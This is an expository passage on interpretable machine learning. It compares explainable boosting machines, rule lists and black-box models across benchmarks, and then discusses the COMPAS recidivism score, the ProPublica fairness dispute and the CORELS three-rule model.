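In 2019 Nori and colleagues published an efficient Python implementation of this approach, the explainable boosting machine (EBM). Amsterdam later tried this type of model for welfare checks. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the algorithm step by step. The algorithm divides each input into bins and starts with every curve at zero. It fits a shallow tree to the remaining error using only the first input, adds a small part of the result to that input's curve, and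 moves on to the next input. After the last input it begins again. Once the single-input curves are finished, it fits pairs of inputs to the remaining error.

The small steps matter because inputs often overlap. With large steps, the model would attribute most of a shared effect to whichever input came first. *Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning* (2025), which applies EBMs to satellite images of storms, notes that a low learning rate makes the order of the inputs nearly irrelevant.

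### Correcting the asthma curve

An expert can correct the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it. Suppose the model subtracts 0.5 points for asthma (an invented figure) and the patient is average in every other way:

| Asthma term | Total score | Predicted risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5, as learned | −2.7 | 6% |
| 0, term deleted | −2.2 | 10% |
| +0.5, redrawn by hand | −1.7 | 15% |

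The edit takes seconds and doesn't change any other term. But the hospital data can't show the right number, because they contain so few asthma patients who went without intensive care. The expert has to estimate it or find other data. Caruana and colleagues show that the correction is possible, but they don't test whether an edited model leads to better decisions about patients.

Deleting the asthma column and retraining would be worse than editing the finished model. The inputs also include wheezing, chronic lung disease and the patient's number of diseases, which counts asthma. A retrained model could use these to relearn part of the misleading link between asthma and lower risk, much as an income model can recover gender from marital status. Caruana and colleagues also warn that removing an input and retraining changes the remaining graphs. Editing the finished model leaves those graphs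 unchanged, although the ones for wheezing or lung disease may already include part of the asthma effect.

Researchers in other fields now edit EBMs in similar ways. *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* (2026) adjusts the curves of a trained model of earthquake ground movement to fit known physics. For wind farms, *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) proposes training the most accurate model first and then letting an expert prune or extend it, even if this reduces accuracy. In medicine, an edit may also lower the test score, because the test data contain the same misleading pattern.

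### Errors that look plausible

The asthma rule was easy to question because it contradicted medical knowledge. A false rule that matched doctors' expectations would probably have gone unchallenged. For example, the age curve in the pneumonia model jumps at 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first jump, through changes in activity or health insurance, and that doctors might treat patients over 85 differently. Both explanations are plausible, but the jumps could also be accidents of the sample, and it's impossible to tell from the graph alone.

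The four rules with which Perreault and colleagues correctly classified the 400 patients in their kidney dataset are a more recent example. They merged the rules from five training runs, pruned the result and picked out these four:

```
IF albumin not 0 AND haemoglobin < 14.9
   AND packed cell volume < 48.3              THEN kidney disease
IF red blood cells abnormal AND haemoglobin < 14.9
   AND packed cell volume < 48.3              THEN kidney disease
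IF diabetes                                   THEN kidney disease
IF red blood cells abnormal AND pus cells normal
   AND blood pressure < 77.4 AND sodium < 143
   AND packed cell volume > 51.3              THEN kidney disease
OTHERWISE                                     no kidney disease
```

The third rule classifies everyone with diabetes as having chronic kidney disease. Diabetes is a major cause of kidney disease, but most people with diabetes don't have it. The rule works on these 400 patients because the dataset has no clear case of someone with diabetes and healthy kidneys. In an ordinary clinic it would produce many false positives. Unlike the asthma rule, it correctly links the condition to higher risk, so a doctor skimming the list might take it as confirmation that the model is sensible.

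The perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because Perreault and colleagues pruned the merged rules on the same 400 patients they then classified. They warn that the dataset is very small and that classifying it perfectly does not prove the rules exact.

They also used RRL, the rule learner that adds up weights, to build a second readable model of the same patients. Its 13 rules also classify every patient correctly, but diabetes is only one of several risk factors in this model. Diabetes adds 0.31 to the score for kidney disease, while a low creatinine level, a sign of healthy kidneys, subtracts 1.00. A doctor who saw only this model would have no reason to think that diabetes determines the diagnosis.

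## The accuracy cost across benchmark datasets

On the pneumonia data, a readable model made of curves predicted deaths slightly better than random forests and boosted trees did. One hospital dataset isn't enough to show whether this is typical. Benchmark studies test many methods on dozens of public datasets, nearly all of them tabular (each case is a row and each input a column). In most of these studies, readable models are somewhat less accurate than black boxes. The gap depends on the dataset, how short the readable model has to be, and which black box it is compared with.

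### Accuracy and size on 30 datasets

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Evidential Rule Learning for Interpretable Classification with Abstention*, compared rule learners, logistic regression and black boxes on 30 classification datasets, with up to 19,000 cases and 64 inputs each. They split each dataset five ways and tested every model on cases it had not seen. These are some of the average results:

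| Model | Rules or leaves | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FERL, compact (fuzzy rules) | 6 | 77.8% |
| C4.5 (decision tree) | 254 | 78.2% |
| Fuzzy-UCS (fuzzy rules) | 1,483 | 78.6% |
| FERL, medium | 43 | 79.2% |
| NeuRules (rules learned by a neural network) | 19 | 79.3% |
| CART (decision tree) | 175 | 79.8% |
| FIGS (sum of small trees) | 28 | 80.6% |
| Logistic regression | – | 81.1% |
| FERL, deep | 143 | 83.2% |
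| Gradient boosting | – | 85.6% |
| Random forest | – | 86.6% |

FERL, the authors' own method, learns fuzzy rules, whose conditions can be partly true. An ordinary rule might have the condition that an applicant earns less than $30,000. A fuzzy version with a margin of $5,000 is fully true up to $25,000, becomes steadily less true above that, and is fully false from $35,000, so it is 0.7 true at $28,000 and 0.2 true at $33,000. In the larger versions of FERL, the algorithm finds the best cut-off in each of many random resamples of the data and widens the margin when those cut-offs differ. The compact version uses ready-made ranges such as "low", "medium" and "high".

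The best accuracy rises quickly with the first added rules and then more slowly. Going from six fuzzy rules to the 28 leaves of FIGS adds 2.9 percentage points, or about 0.13 per extra leaf. The next 115 rules, up to deep FERL, add 2.6 points, or about 0.02 each. The random forest is another 3.4 points more accurate. In 1,000 cases, the forest would make about 134 errors, deep FERL 168, FIGS 194 and the six fuzzy rules 222.

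Extra rules don't help if the algorithm chooses them badly. CART uses six times as many leaves as FIGS and is less accurate, and Fuzzy-UCS, with 1,483 rules, is barely more accurate than the compact model with six. Part of the apparent accuracy loss from readability therefore comes from poor search. The comparison also leaves out the optimal trees that Babbar and colleagues describe, so a better search might raise the whole curve a little.

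Logistic regression beats every rule learner except deep FERL, and the difference between those two is not statistically significant. Someone who wants a readable model may therefore do as well with logistic regression, which has one weight per input, as with 143 fuzzy rules.

### When a rule model stops being readable

Researchers have not agreed on how large a model can be and still count as readable. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* puts the limit at about seven rules or nodes, based on a theory of how much people can hold in mind. The article summarises a 2022 study by Sofie Goethals of the University of Antwerp and two colleagues, who kept their readable models to that size. They counted any tree, rule set or linear model with more than 50 elements as a black box. By this standard, the compact version of FERL is readable but scores 8.8 points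 lower than the random forest, and deep FERL is a black box.

A limit of seven seems too strict for a person who has the rules on paper and doesn't have to remember them. What the person wants to check also matters. In a balanced tree with 143 leaves, an applicant's path has only about seven questions, but an auditor looking for an unfair rule would have to go through all 143 leaves.

Counting fuzzy rules understates how hard they are to follow, because one case can reach several leaves at once. Suppose an applicant reaches one leaf with a strength of 0.75, where 80% of past borrowers repaid, and another with a strength of 0.25, where 40% did. FERL treats each leaf's shortfall from a full strength of 1 as ignorance and combines the two leaves with a formula called Dempster's rule. The result is 0.60 for repaying, 0.19 for not repaying and 0.21 for "don't know". A loan officer could read both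 leaves and still be unable to work out these figures.

In return, the model can give more than one class as its answer, adding a second whenever it trails the leading class by no more than the "don't know" share. Here the gap of 0.41 is larger than that share, so the model predicts only repayment. Deep FERL gave a single class in 74% of cases, and its answers, single or multiple, included the correct class 92% of the time. A bank could pass the other 26% of cases to a human, which might recover some of the lost accuracy. But it could do the same with a black box's doubtful cases, and in this comparison the random forest was better at identifying which of its predictions were doubtful.

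### Why the cost varies between datasets

An average over 30 datasets hides large differences between them. Goethals and colleagues compared readable and black-box models on 90 two-class datasets. For each dataset, they took the best of three readable models (a decision tree, a rule list and logistic regression) and the best black box, chosen from random forests, neural networks, support vector machines and any oversized readable models. The black box had the higher F1 on 62 of the 90 datasets (69%), usually by a small margin but by a very large one on a few. The readable model did at least as well on the other 28.

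INSEAD Knowledge reports this result as almost 70% of datasets needing no sacrifice of accuracy, which is nearly the reverse. Both statements can be true only if most of the black boxes' wins are too small to count as a sacrifice. A manager who read only the article would expect a smaller loss of accuracy than the data support.

The 69% figure is also hard to interpret because the researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test cases, choosing from up to six black boxes but only three readable models. With more candidates, the black boxes had more chances of a lucky score. On the other hand, the study left out boosted trees, which are often the strongest black boxes on tabular data.

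Elhadri and colleagues, whose network produced some of the census rules, also tested it on six other datasets. Their macro F1 scores show how uneven the cost can be:

| Task | Better of decision tree and logistic regression | XGBoost | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which bank customers will leave | 73.5 | 75.0 | 1.5 |
| Credit risk | 70.1 | 71.6 | 1.5 |
| Spam email | 92.1 | 95.7 | 3.6 |
| Ratings of cars | 93.2 | 97.4 | 4.2 |
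| Type of forest cover | 84.4 | 94.2 | 9.8 |
| Phases of hand gestures | 44.8 | 63.8 | 19.0 |

A bank would lose little accuracy by using a readable model for either of the first two tasks, but a gesture recognition system would lose a lot. Elhadri and colleagues' own model closes most of the gap on gesture recognition, scoring 63.4, but uses an average of 32 active features per decision. On forest cover, it scores 87.8 and uses an average of 115.

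Goethals and colleagues used standard measurements of each dataset to explain the size of the accuracy gap, and five of these measurements were statistically significant. Two measure how well a straight boundary separates the classes. The black box's lead is larger when the separation is poor, which makes sense because logistic regression can draw only straight boundaries and a tree with seven nodes can make only a few cuts. Two others measure how much of the information in the inputs is irrelevant. This noise makes both kinds of model less accurate, but the gap shrinks because black boxes lose more, perhaps because a flexible model is more likely to fit noise as if it were a pattern. The fifth is the error rate of a classifier that gives each case the label of the most similar known case. A high rate means that the classes overlap, which also makes both kinds of model less accurate.

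Whether someone repays a loan or commits another crime depends on many things that are missing from the datasets, so data about people tend to be noisy. This may help explain why the accuracy gap is small on the two banking tasks, and it fits Rudin's view that simple models often suffice for such decisions.

### Comparing readable models with each other

The largest recent benchmark, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. Seven methods classified cases in 79 datasets, and nine predicted numbers, such as prices, in the other 137. Four methods, including EBMs, did both, so they count twice in the sixteen. The classifiers were EBMs, IGANN (a neural version of additive models), logistic regression, greedy and optimal decision trees, naive Bayes (which combines the inputs' separate probabilities)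 and k-nearest neighbours (which looks at the most similar known cases).

For predicting numbers, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, generally performed best. For classification, Billa and colleagues found that the best method varied by dataset, and a dataset's measured properties did not reliably predict which method that would be. Someone who needs a readable classifier should therefore try several. This can take time because the methods that search for the smallest models were much slower to train.

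The study included no black-box models, so its results don't show how much accuracy is lost by choosing a readable one. Seven readable classifiers could rank about equally whether they all match a random forest or all trail it by ten points.

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) dispute that black boxes have a general advantage. They focus on the family of additive models that includes EBMs. Billa and colleagues call the evidence strong but the scope narrow, since the study leaves out many other readable methods. The finding is compatible with the weak results for short rule lists, because an additive model can bend each feature's curve as much as the data require, while a list of seven rules has to give large groups of people the same prediction. But an additive model can be too long to read in full, like the readmission model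 with its 4,000 terms.

### Explainable boosting machines against tabular foundation models

Black-box models have improved a great deal since 2024. For many years, boosted trees were the strongest general method for tabular data, but tabular foundation models now lead. These are large neural networks that make predictions on new datasets without retraining. TabPFN is the best-known family.

Developers train these models mostly on artificial tables. To make a table, a program draws a random network of causes and effects, computes each quantity from its causes with a random function, and picks some quantities as inputs and one as the outcome. Developers then train the neural network to use the table's complete rows to predict the missing outcomes in the others. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of this kind whose first training stage uses 32 million tables, in 500,000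 batches of 64. After training, a bank can give the model data on its past loans and a new applicant, and the model predicts the applicant's outcome in the same way.

The latest comparison with EBMs comes from *TabArena* (2025), a public benchmark that its organisers keep updating. It has 51 datasets, 38 for classification and 13 for predicting numbers. They range from 748 to 150,000 rows and cover fields such as finance and healthcare, according to *Test-Time Compute for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). TabArena ranks methods by Elo rating, a system best known from chess, in which the difference between two ratings gives the chance that one method beats the other on a dataset:

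P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Cheng and colleagues report the ratings of 99 entries as of October 2026. The third column of the table below shows the results of applying the formula to these ratings. The last column shows how much lower the best method's error on each dataset is, on average, than the error of the method in that row.

| Method | Elo | Chance that an EBM beats it | Best method's error is lower by |
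|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,957 | 2% | 4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 3% | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 29% | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | – | 21% |
| Random forest | 1,173 | 61% | 23% |
| Linear model | 988 | 82% | 34% |

The last four rows show each method at its best, with tuned settings and several versions combined. A single tuned EBM, which is easier to read than a combination, has a rating of 1,220. Cheng and colleagues have a competing product, but their rating for TabPFN-3.5 is close to the 1,866 its developers report in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026).

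An EBM is therefore more likely than not to beat a random forest, but it would beat TabPFN-3.5 on only one or two of the 51 datasets. Elo ratings count wins and ignore margins, so a 3% chance of winning doesn't mean a huge loss of accuracy. The last column is more informative about size. If an EBM makes 100 errors, the best method for that dataset would make about 79 on average. (This is a simplification, since TabArena's error measures also take account of how confident the predictions are.)

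In TabArena's first results, from June 2025, the corresponding figure for EBMs was 14%. It has since risen to 21%, mainly because new models have improved the best result on each dataset. Claims that additive models match black boxes should therefore specify the date and the models compared. Kruschel and colleagues published their claim before most of today's foundation models existed.

Lending is one area where foundation models now lead. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), TabPFN-3 had a higher AUC than CatBoost, a leading program for boosted trees, on 13 of 14 datasets for predicting which borrowers will default. The number of wins doesn't show whether the improvement is large enough to matter to a lender or to justify using a model that nobody can read.

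Foundation models are also harder to inspect than earlier black boxes. A random forest trained on a bank's loans contains trees built from those loans, whereas TabPFN's weights contain nothing about the bank, because the model works out each answer from the table it receives. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) describes the understanding of how these models reach predictions as very limited, though its experiments found recognisable intermediate steps when the model did arithmetic. Cheng and colleagues cite research suggesting that several such models end by comparing the new case with similar known ones. This is a useful clue to how they work, but it wouldn't tell a rejected applicant which facts counted against them.

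### What the benchmarks leave out

Most benchmarks test a model on randomly chosen cases from the same source as its training data, but a lender has to predict the behaviour of future applicants, who may differ from past ones. BeyondArena, another benchmark that Cheng and colleagues used, includes datasets whose test cases come from a later period or from different groups. On its 98 classification datasets, tuned linear models rated 949, almost level with tuned random forests at 962. The best foundation models rated far higher, at around 1,400. The ranking doesn't include EBMs or rule lists, so it is unclear whether they would do as well.

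Many of the datasets are also small, and researchers have used the same public ones for decades. A flexible model usually gains more from extra data than a short rule list does, so the accuracy gap may be larger for an agency with millions of records.

A further problem is that inventors often test their own methods. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez did so, as did Elhadri and colleagues. Murali Krishnan and Hougen (2026) also tested their own rule learner in *SR4-Fit*, and report that it competes with black boxes on 14 datasets, only six of them for classification. Billa and colleagues warn that such comparisons can unintentionally favour the new method, for example if its inventors tune it for longer than they tune its rivals. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez's results are more convincing on this point than most, because their best model lost to both random forests and gradient boosting.

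Images and raw text are largely absent from these benchmarks. A rule about a single pixel means nothing to a reader, so images must first be converted into meaningful inputs. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez used a neural network to detect attributes that people can name in photographs of 200 bird species, then trained readable models on those attributes. Deep FERL identified 65% of the birds correctly and logistic regression 71%. Logistic regression fell to 58% when restricted to as many attributes as FERL used, so its advantage came from weighing more attributes than a person could easily follow. Only the last step is readable with either model. If the network wrongly detects a red wing, the rules will still treat the red wing as real. A black box may be the only feasible option for tasks such as face recognition, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

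### Readable copies of black boxes

Rule extraction is an attempt to have both accuracy and readability. In the simplest method, an analyst trains a black box on the real outcomes, replaces each outcome in the data with the black box's prediction, and trains a small tree or rule list on the altered data. The small model learns to imitate the black box, and its fidelity is the share of cases on which the two agree.

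Suppose a random forest refuses applicants 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 from the loan table. It is right about nine of the ten applicants, and its only error is applicant 3, who repaid. An analyst copies the forest with a single rule, "IF missed payments THEN refuse", which refuses applicants 1, 3, 6 and 7. The rule agrees with the forest on nine applicants, so its fidelity is 90%, but its accuracy is 80%. If the bank uses the forest to decide and the rule to explain, it will refuse applicant 2, who has no missed payments, and explain the refusal with a rule that implies approval.

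This doesn't matter if the bank discards the forest and uses the copy to make decisions, because the rule is then the actual reason for each decision. Copying may even produce a better short model than training on the real outcomes. Goethals and colleagues found a slight average improvement across their 90 datasets, which came from those where the black box was more accurate. They suggest that the black box filters out some of the noise before the small model is trained. Murali Krishnan and Hougen also use a forest as a temporary aid. Their method collects rules from its trees, fits the rules' weights to the real outcomes, and deletes rules that contribute little, so the final model doesn't need to agree with the forest.

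If the black box stays in use, fidelity matters a lot. Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Random Forests*, compared 12 ways of copying or summarising a forest of 500 trees on 67 benchmark datasets and 11 simulations. They kept most of the copies short by requiring each leaf of a tree to contain at least 10% of the training cases, which allows at most ten leaves.

The inTrees method had the best average rank for agreement with the forest on the 39 classification datasets. It takes rules directly from the forest's trees, removes unnecessary conditions, and arranges the most accurate rules in a list. Two small trees trained on the forest's predictions came next. Because the main results are ranks, they show that inTrees usually imitates a forest better than its rivals do, but not whether it agrees with the forest in 80% of cases or 98%. Anyone who relies on a copy of a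 forest has to measure its fidelity on their own data.

Mairhöfer and colleagues also checked whether each copy used the same inputs as the forest, and the copies that best matched its predictions often did not. In one simulation, the outcome depended on whether exactly one of two conditions was true, and 18 other inputs had no direct effect. A method called RuleFit matched the forest's predictions best but relied on a rather different mix of inputs.

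On the benchmark datasets, picking out the forest's most typical tree was the method that stayed closest to the forest's inputs. Such a tree can be hard to read. In the classification simulations, it had between 25 and 76 splits, while most other copies of the forest had fewer than ten. It can also mislead, because individual trees in a forest often split on irrelevant inputs. In one simulation, the typical tree used all 92 irrelevant inputs.

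A copy with high fidelity can therefore give the wrong reasons for a model's decisions, which is a serious weakness in an audit for bias. If a black box refuses applicants mainly because of their district, and people in that district also tend to have low incomes, a copy could reproduce nearly all of its decisions with a rule about income. An auditor who read the copy would find no mention of district and might clear the model, even though two applicants with the same income could get different decisions depending on where they live.

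## Predicting reoffending with a secret score and with three rules

COMPAS is a risk score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its owner keeps the calculation secret, so anyone who suspects racial bias has to test the score's outputs and infer what produces them. A list of three rules predicts reoffending about as well. Critics of black-box models often cite this result, but it is weaker evidence for their case than it seems, partly because COMPAS may not be complicated and reoffending is hard to predict by any method.

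COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, which now trades as Equivant, developed the score in the 1990s. Its questionnaire has 137 items, some of which staff fill in from criminal records. Defendants have to say whether their parents ever went to prison and how many of their friends take illegal drugs, as *Understanding risk with FOTRES?* describes. The software produces separate scores from 1 to 10 for general and violent reoffending. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. More than a million offenders have been assessed since 1998, according to Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?*

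### Error rates by race

ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, tested the score in 2016 on people from Broward County, Florida. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains the method. The journalists obtained two years of scores through a public-records request, then searched court and jail records for new arrests within two years. They treated a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. These are their counts for the two largest groups, with the rates that follow from them:

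| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate (share who reoffended) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate (share of reoffenders with a low score) | 28% | 48% |
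| Precision | 63% | 59% |

Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people. The developer, equivant, rejected this conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*, arguing that the score has "predictive parity", meaning that a medium or high score is about equally reliable for both groups, as the precision figures show. White defendants fared slightly worse by that measure, since 41% of those flagged did not reoffend, compared with 37% of Black defendants. ProPublica replied that a score that looks fair to the judges who use it can look very different to the people it wrongly classifies.

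### Why both sides could be right

Both sides were using correct figures. Precision, the false negative rate and the false positive rate are tied together by the base rate, *p*. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the score flags *pN* × (1 − false negative rate) of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of false positives, and dividing by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

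false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − false negative rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016). If two groups have different base rates, the first factor differs, so at least one of the other terms must differ too. The table below shows this for two invented groups of 1,000 people each, where 500 people reoffend in group A and 400 in group B.

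| | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Precision | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 200 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Group B, matching A on precision and false negatives | 240 | 160 | 60% | 40% | 27% |
| Group B, matching A on precision and false positives | 360 | 240 | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Group B, matching A on both kinds of error | 240 | 240 | 50% | 40% | 40% |

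A score can have the same precision, false negative rate and false positive rate for two groups only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score never flags anyone wrongly. In Broward County, a score with equal precision and equal false negative rates would have given Black defendants a false positive rate 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders.

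Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters most, as Amsterdam later had to for its welfare-check model. There is a good case for the false positive rate when a wrong flag can keep a person in jail. But equalising it would usually require a court to set a different cut-off for each race, so two people with the same estimated risk could get different treatment.

ProPublica's base rates are also too high. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that the dataset included some reoffenders whom a two-year cut-off should have excluded. Correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45% to 36%. The correction also changes precision but makes little difference to the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

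### Secrecy and complexity

ProPublica also tested whether race itself affected the scores. It used a regression to control for sex, age band, number of earlier offences, severity of charge and later reoffending, and found that Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score.

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, dispute what this shows. They looked at the lowest COMPAS score at each age, which should belong to people with no criminal history and low-risk answers. These scores form a curve that falls fastest among the young, rather than the straight line that COMPAS's documentation implies. After subtracting this age effect, the researchers tried to predict the rest of the score. Adding race to their best model reduced its typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506, so they suspect that COMPAS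 depends on race weakly, if at all, once age and criminal history are known.

The researchers criticise ProPublica for assuming that age has a linear effect. ProPublica's published regression instead uses three age bands, but these have a similar weakness. The median age was 27 for Black defendants and 33 for white ones, and both ages fall in the band from 25 to 45. The regression treats people of these two ages alike, although COMPAS gives the younger person a higher score, so it could attribute some of the effect of age to race. The researchers' reconstruction is also incomplete, because they had none of the answers about work, education or drug use.

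Outsiders have to argue about this only because the formula is secret. According to the documentation, the violence score has a simple form:

score = −*w*₁ × age − *w*₂ × age at first arrest + *w*₃ × history of violence + *w*₄ × problems with work and education + *w*₅ × history of non-compliance

The last three inputs are subtotals of 26 questionnaire items. Most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and do not count toward the risk scores, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*. If the documentation is roughly right, COMPAS is a points-based score with hidden weights, and Rudin agrees that it would be interpretable if the company published it. Its performance is therefore weak evidence about complex models such as random forests.

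Keeping the formula secret still does harm. Rudin and colleagues recount that Glenn Rodríguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated COMPAS score. He found the mistake on his form but, without the formula, could not show that it had affected the score. In Wisconsin, a defendant named Loomis argued unsuccessfully that using a secret score violated his right to due process.

Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If each entry independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, about 75% of forms with 137 entries contain at least one error, compared with 25% of forms with 28 entries and 3% of those with three. But even a short public score depends on correct data. In California, someone mistyped a defendant's criminal history into a simple scoring system, and the defendant killed a bystander after his release.

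### The three rules

Angelino and colleagues used ProPublica's data to find out whether a readable model could match COMPAS. Their algorithm, CORELS, produced this list, in which "priors" are earlier offences:

```
IF male AND aged 18 to 20              THEN predict reoffending
ELSE IF aged 21 to 23 AND 2-3 priors   THEN predict reoffending
ELSE IF more than 3 priors             THEN predict reoffending
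ELSE                                   predict no reoffending
```

CORELS had about 122 candidate conditions to choose from, which can form 1.8 million ordered lists of three and 25 billion lists of five. Branch and bound discards any family of lists whose opening rules already make too many errors, as in the loan example. CORELS also skips any rule that would decide fewer than 0.5% of the training cases (32 people out of 6,217), because it could not correct enough errors to offset the penalty of 0.005 per rule. Two partial lists with the same conditions in a different order cover the same people, so the algorithm extends only the better one. When people with identical records have different outcomes, every list must misclassify some of them, so the algorithm can count those errors in advance.

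The search ends when no remaining partial list could lead to a better score than the best complete list, which proves that list optimal. On this data, the proof took less than a minute.

Across ten rounds of testing on people left out of training, the CORELS lists averaged 66.5% accuracy and COMPAS averaged 66.0%. Each test group had about 692 people, so the difference is three or four people per group. Both methods' accuracy varied by nearly two percentage points from group to group, so a difference this small doesn't show that either method is more accurate.

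A defence lawyer could dispute much of the list. It flags a 19-year-old man with no earlier offences but not a woman of the same age and record. It also flags a 60-year-old with four offences from decades ago, because the third rule ignores age and how long ago the offences happened. Removing sex from the rules would not necessarily make them fairer. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women whom COMPAS rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with that rating, so a score that treats the sexes alike can overstate women's risk.

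Angelino and colleagues found that the rule lists, like COMPAS, had much higher false positive rates for Black defendants than for white ones. The best lists did not use race even when the researchers included it as an input, so race was not the direct cause. But Black defendants in the data were younger and had more recorded offences, 4.4 on average compared with 2.6. Rudin and colleagues tested an even simpler rule that predicts a new arrest for everyone aged 24 or under. Its false positive rate was about ten percentage points higher for Black defendants.

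Readers of that rule can see that it treats young people as risky, and anyone who knows the two groups' ages can work out how it will affect each group. They can then argue about whether a court should use age at all, whereas with COMPAS they first have to argue about what the score measures.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin, who helped develop CORELS, argues from such cases that people should stop explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. A post-hoc explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten. A defendant who cannot tell whether they are that person cannot rely on the explanation.

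A court could partly meet this objection by running both models on the defendant and checking that their predictions agree. But the two models could still reach the same prediction in different ways, as with the copies of random forests. Rudin gives the example of a model that uses only age and criminal history. Both are correlated with race, so an explanation such as "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match many of the model's predictions even though the model doesn't use race. She sees ProPublica's regression as a mistake of this kind.

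Black boxes also make it hard to account for facts missing from the data. COMPAS's risk scores leave out the seriousness of the current charge, and some judges may not know this. One defendant charged with kidnapping received the lowest possible score because he had no earlier offences. With a published points system, a judge could see the omission and decide how much weight to give the charge.

Rudin disputes that there is a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and adds that readable models can even improve accuracy. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the models, noticing errors in the data and fixing them. On benchmarks with fixed datasets, interpretable models are somewhat less accurate on average, but those benchmarks don't measure this benefit.

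Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require companies to report how well interpretable models perform on the same task. This seems easier to enforce, because regulators wouldn't have to decide whether two models are equally accurate.

### Why noisy data leave room for simple models

Rudin explains the success of simple models using the Rashomon set, the set of models whose error is within a small margin (say, one percentage point) of the best model's. She argues that when this set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

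She only outlines why uncertain data would make the set large, but a small calculation illustrates the idea. Suppose two models disagree about 10% of people, and model A is right about a share *q* of them. Model B is right about the rest, so their error rates differ by 10% × (2*q* − 1).

| Share of disagreements in which A is right | Difference in error |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 points |
| 75% | 5 points |
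| 55% | 1 point |

If the inputs determine the outcome, the better model can be right every time, and B falls far outside the Rashomon set. If the outcome is close to a coin toss for these people, neither model can do much better than the other, and B stays within one point of A. Noise lets models give different predictions for many more people while remaining almost equally accurate, so a short list can leave out the finer distinctions that a complex model makes, because they rarely help.

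The argument is only about what is likely, so a large set of models could still consist entirely of complicated ones. Having many similarly accurate models is also uncomfortable for defendants, because their predictions can depend on which model is used. When Angelino and colleagues trained CORELS on ten overlapping samples of the same data, some runs produced a fourth rule that flags people aged 23 to 25 with two or three earlier offences. A 24-year-old with two earlier offences would be flagged under that list but not under the published one, and the two lists differ too little in overall accuracy to justify either decision.

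### How predictable reoffending is

If noise explains why three rules can match COMPAS, their similar accuracy may mean only that neither predicts very well. Dressel and Farid (2018) provide evidence for this in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*. They recruited people online, most with little or no expertise in criminal justice, and showed them short descriptions of Broward defendants, with facts such as age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. The participants were about as accurate as COMPAS, and so was a simple linear model that used only age and the number of previous convictions.

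Correcting the error in ProPublica's dataset makes the accuracy figures look even weaker. With the corrected reoffending rate of 36%, someone who predicted that nobody would reoffend would be right 64% of the time. COMPAS is right about 65% of the time, so a three-rule list does not achieve much by matching it. COMPAS scores still contain some information, since ProPublica found that they ranked about 66% of pairs of defendants correctly, compared with 50% for random guesses.

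Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got similar results, with 64% accuracy for people, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for logistic regression. Dressel and Farid had told participants after each answer whether they were right, which judges rarely find out so quickly. When Lin and colleagues withheld this feedback and asked about violent reoffending, which was much rarer at 11%, people were only 60% accurate. COMPAS and logistic regression both reached 89%, the same accuracy as predicting that nobody would reoffend.

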